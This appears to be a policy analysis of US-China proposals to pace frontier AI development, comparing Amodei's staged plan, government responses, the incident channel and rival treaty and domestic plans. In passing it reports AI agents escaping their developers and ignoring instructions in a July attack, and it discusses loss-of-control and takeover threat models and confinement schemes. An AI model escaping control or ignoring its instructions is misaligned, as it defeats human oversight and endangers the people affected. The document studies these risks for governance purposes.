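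An article in The Korea Times objects to a package deal. It argues for keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest, saying that "existential risks can't become bargaining chips". In its view, each side should simply learn what the other fears about AI and how the other is addressing those fears. The article mentions a warning from a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Tying the talks to chip controls would seem to confirm that warning.

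The objection that cooperation doesn't require leverage is strong for modest forms of cooperation. If a Chinese laboratory learns how OpenAI's agents escaped, China and the United States both benefit and neither gives up its position. But if China agreed to slow down, it would be giving up its chance to catch up and would want something in return. The two countries could keep incident reports and safety tests out of the bargaining, but probably not a limit on the pace of AI development.

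### Whether hostile language spoils the talks

Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser whose letter appeared in The Straits Times, thinks the way Amodei writes about China has made negotiation harder. He considers it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei has labelled it "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He cites a study which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat.

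Falcucci acknowledges that the study concerned the public, not the political leaders who make decisions, so it offers little evidence of how Beijing would respond to Amodei. It may be more relevant to America, where a president would have to defend an agreement to voters and, if it were a formal treaty, win two-thirds of the Senate. People who have heard for years that a Chinese lead would be a disaster may not accept a treaty that lets China catch up.

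Chinese critics seem to object to the policies at least as much as to the words. In another Global Times article, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) reports that Chinese experts think the American call to slow down and the American refusal to do so both aim to contain China. Qi reads Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the US lead, which is hard to dispute, since Amodei wrote, in a passage Qian quotes, that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". A politer essay proposing the same policies would probably have met the same response.

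Hostile language doesn't make agreements impossible. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles with it in 1987. By then he had met Mikhail Gorbachev several times and both men had softened their tone, which suggests that changing the language before signing helps.

Language about the danger of a Chinese lead could do the most harm to a bargain like the one Salib and Goldstein propose. Washington could say it will restrict China's chips only as long as China races, and Beijing would then know how to get the restrictions lifted. But if Washington says that a Chinese lead is a grave danger because of how China is governed, Beijing will expect the restrictions to stay even after it slows down. Calling for an American lead "as large as possible" creates the same problem, because no lead would be large enough to end the controls.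 American negotiators could threaten restrictions without making either claim, and their promise to lift them would be easier to believe.

Falcucci prefers to emphasize shared losses. In the worked example, this means getting each country to see disaster as worse, which makes a mutual pause more attractive and reduces the trust it requires. The July attack on Hugging Face is useful evidence for making that case, because the agents ignored their instructions and no government was involved. The October Global Times article cites the same attack and suggests that the two countries begin with arrangements for reporting incidents and testing AI agents. According to the New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

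## How Washington and Beijing have responded

Neither government has endorsed Amodei's plan or proposed the kind of trade that Salib and Goldstein want. The Trump administration rejects limits on how fast companies develop AI, and Beijing first responded to the September essay with a protest. But each has taken up parts of the plan, and in September the two governments began talking about AI risks.

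### The Trump administration

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in those talks, ruled out a pause four days before Amodei's essay appeared. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on 8 September. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), points out that his reasoning depends on what China does. A Chinese offer might therefore change his mind, but he might still refuse.

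Trump's objection doesn't depend on China. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, as White House documents now do. In the same speech, he said SI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he told reporters that the two countries could work on safeguards together, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

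After the summit, Bessent gave a more specific reason for staying ahead, saying that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a better argument against a long delay than against a short one. By the earlier estimate, a 60-day waiting period would delay each new American model by only 12 to 30 days, because research would continue with the older model during the wait. After a delay that short, American companies' customers would probably still have stronger defensive tools than Chinese attackers.

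The administration has been much more willing to restrict who can use a model. According to the Center for American Progress, an executive order of 2 June led to a secret "voluntary framework" for frontier models that works like a licensing system. The government also used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Chinese open-weight models are exempt from the framework, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American models do.

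Washington already blocks models, a power Amodei wants it to have, but it does so without the defined process he asks for. Its restrictions apply mainly to releases, so a company can still train models and use them for its own research.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. It most resembles the first stage of Amodei's plan, but an auditor who visits occasionally would see much less than an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop. None of the reported terms limits how fast a company may train new models. The terms also seem loose, since OpenAI counts its four narrow outside assessments towards its commitments.

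### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. Common Dreams reports that it would also pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal regulations. When Amodei published his five principles for legislation, Casar replied that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

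A pause of that kind could last for years, because Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law. The pause would not bind Chinese companies, which the AI Futures Project thinks would need about a year to catch up if America halted. The permanent ban would be hard to apply because models already outperform people at some intellectual tasks and fail at others. Regulators would need a workable test for when a model had surpassed human abilities in general.

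The rival federal proposals (the industry draft from October and the unfinished FRONTIER Act) are much milder. Congress is close to passing only one part of Amodei's programme, the chip controls in the defence bill.

The Sanders and Casar bill has almost no chance this year. It would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and it will lapse if it is unfinished when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The next Congress may be more receptive, since Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence and said they could not "wait until 2027". She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand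 times smarter than they are. Wang asked AI researchers to change course but did not ask for a ban.

States have gone further than Congress on outside checks. According to the Center for American Progress, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. An audit gives outsiders much less than permanent access, but developers covered by the law will not be able to refuse one.

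### Beijing's protest

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) remarks in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. This looks less strange in hindsight, because Amodei had asked Washington to crack down on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, and the Commerce Department did so two months later.

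The state-run Global Times reported the ministry's remarks and quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal hostile. He said Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models in the meantime. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robots and other embodied AI in Shenzhen, argued that if AI decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business. His argument helps explain why a ministry answered a chief executive's essay.

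All three were speaking to a newspaper that had chosen its theme, so they are a poor sample of Chinese opinion. Still, China makes the same complaint about chips in friendlier settings. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published a week before the Shenzhen summit, supported talks on AI risk and accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while restricting high-tech exports.

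These objections concern Amodei's motives and American trade policy. They leave open whether Chinese leaders think advanced AI could escape human control.

### Chinese views on losing control

Chinese officials have acknowledged the danger of losing control of AI since at least September 2024, when a national cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework includes the risk that future AI could acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. The committee's second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. The framework is guidance and doesn't oblige companies to slow down or submit to outside evaluators.

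President Xi Jinping has made the same point in general terms. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes as a forum for AI governance, he said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". The Center for American Progress notes that most coverage of the speech focused on his support for open models. It also cites Qian's observation that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways. The phrase might refer to an agent that escapes its developers, but a party official may also worry about a model that produces material the censors can't stop.

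The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to take runaway AI seriously, because an AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The center thinks the party probably feels able to manage Chinese labs and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If this is right, Beijing has a strong interest in limits on American companies and less interest in limits on its own.

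Some Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several other Chinese researchers joined Bengio and other Western colleagues in signing a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. More than two years later, Amodei proposed a similar principle, that the law should prevent full recursive self-improvement.

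More recently, prominent Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* describes a forum held in Hong Kong shortly after Amodei and Altman published essays on AI risk on 30 November. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development mattered more than anything else and that China shouldn't hold back its AI industry unnecessarily. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI development strategy, said evidence and the market should determine the pace of progress, rather than appeals from powerful people with their own interests.

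But they disagree with Amodei less than these remarks suggest. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Xue Lan, the dean of the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian works, said recursive self-improvement had already begun, though he wants continuous checks on how models behave instead of slower development. Gong wants to regulate AI much like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory reporting of incidents. Aircraft manufacturers that can't meet the standards have to wait until they can, so a strict version of Gong's proposal could delay a dangerous model as much as Amodei's capability thresholds would.

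### The incident channel and the dialogue

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began in September 2026 as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two delegations.

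Trump and Xi then met in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

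The missing definition of an incident matters more than the two names. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a channel would be most useful if one country's escaped AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, because the first country's government would need a way to convince its rival that it was not attacking.

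A message on the channel might not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack would also say that its agents had escaped. The other side would want evidence, such as the agents' logs, and a way to check it. A government also can't report an escape it doesn't know about, and Congress has not required AI companies to tell the federal government when their agents escape. Amodei's proposed law would make them disclose serious incidents, so the third stage of his plan depends partly on the second.

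A hotline is also useful only if someone answers it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television, recognises part of this problem. It says the two governments should settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. These demands are sensible and more specific than anything in the September statements.

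Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress had published five requests. The table compares them with the announced results.

| What the Center for American Progress asked for | What the governments had announced by early December |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An agreement to set up an incident channel |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None |
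| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with a date but no mention of pacing |
| A joint declaration that both countries should publish alignment research | None |
| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate statements; China's November statement mentions human control |

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China. Around the start of September, China Central Television published a post setting two conditions for talks on AI. The two countries should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that its rules also bind its own companies, including through outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States mostly meets the second condition already. That seems generous, since the federal licensing system is secret and the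 Illinois audits don't begin until 2028.

Its request about alignment research is the easiest to carry out without an agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might want to publish safety techniques even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could build them into open-weight models that people use worldwide. But some of these techniques also make models more useful, so publishing them could help a competitor.

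Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, proposed a more permanent arrangement in a plan he drafted with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Delegations would meet four times a year in a neutral country, preferably Switzerland, with nuclear weapons high on the agenda. China's armed forces and security ministries would take part, because civilian regulators could not deal with the most serious risks. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow it. His plan keeps Bessent and He as leaders of the talks. Their seniority helps, but they also negotiate over tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily hold up the work on AI.

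### Shenzhen and the November round

By November both sides wanted to discuss how developers test models. Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before their release. Yuyuan Tantian reported that the September meeting had been too short for specifics. It expected the next one to work on common categories of risk, including which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. Gilad Abiri proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system.

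Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both thought it would be good to have at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

The most concrete result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA notes that this appears in no written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander would have to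 approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The understanding covers military use of AI and does nothing to slow the development of new models.

The two governments scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither seems to have published an account of the meeting by early December, so it isn't clear whether it took place or achieved anything. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

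Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such talks. This fits Anthropic's claim that talks are most likely to succeed when America is well ahead. But Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing announced in September or November contradicts him.

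### How much of the plan each government accepts

The table matches these responses to the parts of Amodei's plan. Neither government has answered the plan point by point, so several entries are inferences from what officials have said and done.

| Part of the plan | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Accepts outside auditors as a voluntary promise by companies | State television wants audits of American companies |
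| Common limits among companies | Restricts some releases but refuses to limit speed | Outside this stage, which covers only democracies |
| Ban on using AI for bioweapons | No agreement announced | No agreement announced |
| Common testing before release | Wants to exchange testing methods | State television has suggested joint testing of dangerous capabilities |
| Limit on the speed of self-improvement | Refuses | No official offer; leading scientists oppose slowing down |
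| Joint halt | Refuses | No official offer |

The two governments are closest on common testing, which is somewhat surprising because Amodei considers a bioweapons ban easier. But they can exchange test methods without a treaty, and each can decide case by case how much to reveal. Common testing also fits the aim Bessent described in August of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. A government can support that aim and still want its own companies to develop AI as fast as they can.

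Each government can cite the other as a reason not to slow AI development. Bessent says America can't pause because China won't, while China Central Television expects Washington to regulate American companies before it asks anything of China. A federal law like the one Amodei proposes would largely meet that Chinese condition. It would also test Bessent's claim, because Beijing would have to decide how to respond to an existing American limit. Trump's opposition to any rule that would "stifle" AI makes such a law unlikely while he is president, unless Congress can override his veto.

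## Other plans, and the order in which they put the stages

The US and Chinese governments each expect the other to move first, and plans for slowing AI differ on who should. Amodei's plan starts with companies and ends with China, although the stages can overlap. Other plans start with an agreement between the two governments, or delay any slowdown until models reach an agreed danger threshold.

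### Starting with a treaty

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is a detailed plan that begins with a treaty. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July, less than three weeks before AI company employees published their letter on pacing. The project's *AI 2040* tells the plan as a story about the years up to 2040 and offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

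Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, describes its story in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the late 2020s, several models as alarming as Claude Mythos convince an American president that the AI race is out of control, and the president proposes joint regulation to Beijing. China accepts because it has similar fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would leave it better off, as Salib and Goldstein would expect. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit.

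According to a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), companies would train better models from the early 2030s under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as capable as the most brilliant humans, then use it to work on alignment in data centres it cannot escape from. By around 2040 they would trust the result enough to go further, but if they didn't, the pause could continue indefinitely.

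Alexander gives several reasons not to prolong the slowdown. Arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might build a dangerous AI with them after a decade or more. Better chips and methods would also make it possible to train such an AI on equipment too small to find.

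Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop development sooner and for longer. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size of frontier runs in 2025, and monitor those above 10²². It would also ban research into better ways of training general AI models. Without that ban, if the compute needed to reach a given capability kept falling by two-thirds a year, as it has historically, a run at the legal limit could match one of 10²⁶ operations in a little over four years.

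Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They don't think the lead is worth much, because if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, says that racing ahead of China would leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. The AI Futures Project estimates the lead at about a year, but Plan A also gives it up. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up so that no single group controls the best AI.

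The MIRI treaty has no end date. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success behind them, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously. This could take decades. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. This condition is harsh, but without it, a departing country with a cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the treaty's training limit in under three hours. It is hard to imagine anyone enforcing the condition against the United States or China.

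An appendix describes how governments might work up to the treaty in six stages, which Scher and colleagues call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and their governments begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports every year and announce large training runs in advance.
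3. They negotiate limits and test ways to check them.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Developers build superintelligence safely.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September belongs to stage two, although neither government has announced the promise about cyberattacks that belongs to stage one. The appendix gives no dates and no test for when to move to the next stage. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows, so an alarming accident could speed up movement through the stages and a trade dispute could stop it.

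Plan A has a similar gap after the treaty begins. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains at length how each side would monitor the other's compute but contains no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious omission, because the two governments would have to agree each time on how far to raise the ceiling, and they would need a rule for what happens to the ceiling if they can't agree.

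If the deal breaks down, Kokotajlo proposes destroying the data centres built since it was made, because otherwise the countries would return to racing with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute as before. Plan A would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia to make this threat credible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that such vulnerable and valuable sites would tempt a government to seize or sabotage them first, or to destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that can survive an attack, and these data centres could not survive one. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent.

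### Starting at home

Within weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo came to prefer a different order. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who recorded an interview with him on 27 and 28 July, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In early August, the AI Futures Project published proposals for doing this, from the easiest to the hardest to carry out.

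The US government could begin with a temporary pause, enforced by requiring companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers. The pause would end once officials had put one of two better policies in place. One would reserve at least 70 per cent of each company's compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the safety research, so a company that used this compute to improve its models would also help its competitors.

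The alternative resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer. Companies could not use a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training. A company that trained a new model every 120 days would therefore always do its research with a model two or three generations old. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would let researchers use each new model before its successor arrived.

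The final option would limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe and the government setting a maximum. In the AI Futures Project's example, the most dangerous period lasts 18 months if development continues at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Regulation lowers that chance to around 40 per cent without letting China get ahead. With three companies at the frontier, the project translates this into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each company.

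If that limit applies to each company and the risks are independent, the total risk comes to 42 per cent over 18 months. But the regulation is meant to lengthen the dangerous period. If that period lasted 30 months, the monthly limit would have to be about 0.6 per cent to keep the total at 40 per cent. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and the project concedes that its own figure is enormously high by comparison. Assessors would also struggle to tell a monthly risk of 0.6 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

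China's progress determines how strict these rules can be. Washington could tighten its limits if China regulated its companies too, and relax them if China sped up. The project is confident that strict pacing should begin around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start strict pacing now, but all support trying milder measures immediately.

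*A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in October 2024, is an earlier plan that puts national rules first. In its first phase, countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions then stop rivalry between countries from undoing these measures. In the last phase, scientists lay the foundations for powerful AI that people can control.

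The phases in *A Narrow Path* make sense in that order only if many countries act in the first one. American laws alone would not prevent a Chinese company from building superintelligence within 20 years. The plan therefore needs something close to a treaty almost from the start, even though it leaves international institutions until later.

### Deciding in advance when to slow down

Governments could also prepare to slow AI down but wait for better evidence of danger before doing so. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, an Institute for Progress report with 23 proposals. They chose measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated, such as making companies' automated research more transparent and giving officials more capacity to understand it.

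If slowing became necessary, the government would restrict automated research that crossed a danger threshold. It would encourage companies to move the freed-up staff and compute to safety, defences and useful products. Safer methods could then let capability research speed up again. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, says the proposals would give countries "more moves they can make on the gameboard".

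IFP also has a political reason for preparing. It worries that a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into crude measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would also hold up safe, ordinary uses of AI.

The institute also wants to extend the American lead, which would give the country more time to manage the risks. A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that this seems to require more of the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. The objection does not apply if export controls extend the lead. Timing is a harder problem, because a threshold is only useful if officials can act after a company crosses it and before the harm occurs. Fist and Khan themselves ask how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stayed exponential.

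OpenAI's proposals also depend on thresholds, but start with companies. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and incident reporting, with the United States in the lead. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not name an initial limit or a date.

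Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on 30 November, hours after Amodei's. They want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, and proof of adequate safeguards before a company crosses each threshold. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman sees the White House Accord as a way to work on such measurements. He and Brockman argue for common standards because, they say, OpenAI's pause in September made it lose ground to competitors. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes them as writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of humanity's future.

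OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For a text of *N* tokens, if the model gave the actual tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexities, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity is appealing as a measure because it changes smoothly as models improve. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ.

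Perplexity is not ready for use in an agreement. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has one of about 5.4 and looks much more capable. Companies could solve this by measuring predictions per character on the same secret text, but perplexity would still miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify the perplexities OpenAI has published, and that the company leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without enforcement, a Chinese company that had not signed up could continue past the limits.

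Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty that also has a trigger. Countries would sign it in advance but pause AI only when national AI safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. This might be easier to sign than an immediate halt because nobody would have to stop yet. But each government would know that its own institute could be wrong or under political pressure, and the institutes of two rival countries might well disagree about whether the risk was unacceptable.

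### The plans side by side

The table compares the plans on four questions. A few entries are inferences because some plans don't address every question directly.

| Plan | Who moves first | What opens the next stage | What part China's progress plays | What ends the restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Companies, by admitting evaluators | No fixed trigger; stages can overlap | Without a deal, the US can slow only by as much as it leads | Waiting periods expire; capability limits rise as safety improves |
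| Plan A | The US president, with an offer to China | Each side can audit nearly all the other's chips | China is behind, so it gains from a tie | Confidence in alignment, around 2040 in the story |
| AI Futures Project's domestic plan | The US government | Better auditing and measurement; a deal if China is willing | Allows about a year of delay | Looming Chinese dominance, or an international agreement that replaces it |
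| MIRI treaty | The US and China together | Growing political will | A lone US pause gains six months; the treaty gives up the lead | Proven alignment methods and controls on misuse |
| *A Narrow Path* | National governments | Rules that prevent superintelligence | Rivalry could undo national rules | No test given; the first phase should hold for 20 years |
| Institute for Progress | The US government, by preparing | Automated research crosses a danger threshold | A longer lead gives more time to manage risks | Safer methods or stronger defences |
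| OpenAI | Companies, through shared standards | Adequate safeguards for the next threshold | No rule for a rival that refuses | Limits rise as safeguards and human abilities improve |

### Home first or treaty first

Starting with a domestic slowdown is faster because one government can act alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order American companies to slow down, with almost no preparation. American rules would also meet China's demand that the United States regulate its own companies first. But until China joins, each month of slowdown shrinks the American lead.

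Putting the treaty first preserves the lead until the treaty takes effect, but companies continue at full speed in the meantime, so it may come too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI will fully automate AI research is the end of 2028. In the scenario discussed in the interview, the president decides in 2028 or 2029 whether to pursue Plan A. If Kokotajlo's estimate is right, there is about an even chance that the acceleration Plan A is meant to prevent will have begun before 2029.

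The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 lasted about 30 months, which gives a rough idea of how long a treaty might take. The table compares that with how long various American slowdowns could last before the lead ran out. As in the earlier estimates, an American delay sets China back by half as much, up to 6.5 months.

| American lead | Complete halt | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
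| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 7 months | 13.5 months | 27 months | 54 months |
| 9 months | 15.5 months | 31 months | 62 months |

If talks moved at that pace, a complete halt would use up even a nine-month lead long before they ended. With development at half speed, a nine-month lead would last just long enough, and at three-quarters speed the lead would last in every case. Slowing down at home before reaching an agreement is therefore risky for a halt but fairly safe for a mild slowdown. Talks that began in January 2027 and took 30 months would end in mid-2029. That would be soon enough if AI could not automate software engineering until 2030, but too late if it could in 2027.

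The order also depends on how long a slowdown needs to last. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei hopes, domestic rules could provide a useful part of it. If alignment takes decades, as Scher and colleagues think it may, a year gained at home makes little difference and negotiators should start on the treaty now. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and suspects he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, Amodei opposes a pause for reasons other than China, and an offer from China to join one would not change his mind.

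Security is a reason to start with a slowdown at home. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they race ahead, China might steal a very capable model soon after they finish it. Slowing down and using the time to improve security could give America a larger lead when the most dangerous models arrive. This works only if companies improve their defences quickly, as Anthropic says it is doing.

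A country that slows down first could weaken its bargaining position, since it gives away something it might have traded. President Kennedy avoided this in June 1963 by announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the test ban less than two months later, after years of failed talks. In 1969, President Nixon gave up biological weapons without any condition, three years before the treaty banning them, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. So restraint at home can help bring about a treaty quickly, but it doesn't ensure that the other side will comply.

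Washington could copy Kennedy's approach by passing a limit on the pace of AI development that tightened if China adopted a similar one and loosened if China sped up. This limit would be harder to apply than a ban on atmospheric tests, which everyone could detect, because American officials cannot see what Chinese companies are training. They could reduce the risk by starting with a limit mild enough that misjudging China's progress for a few months would do little harm, such as a 60-day waiting period, and by beginning work on verification with China at the same time. Whether the United States acts first or negotiates first matters much more for a complete halt, which would need China's agreement beforehand or within about a year.
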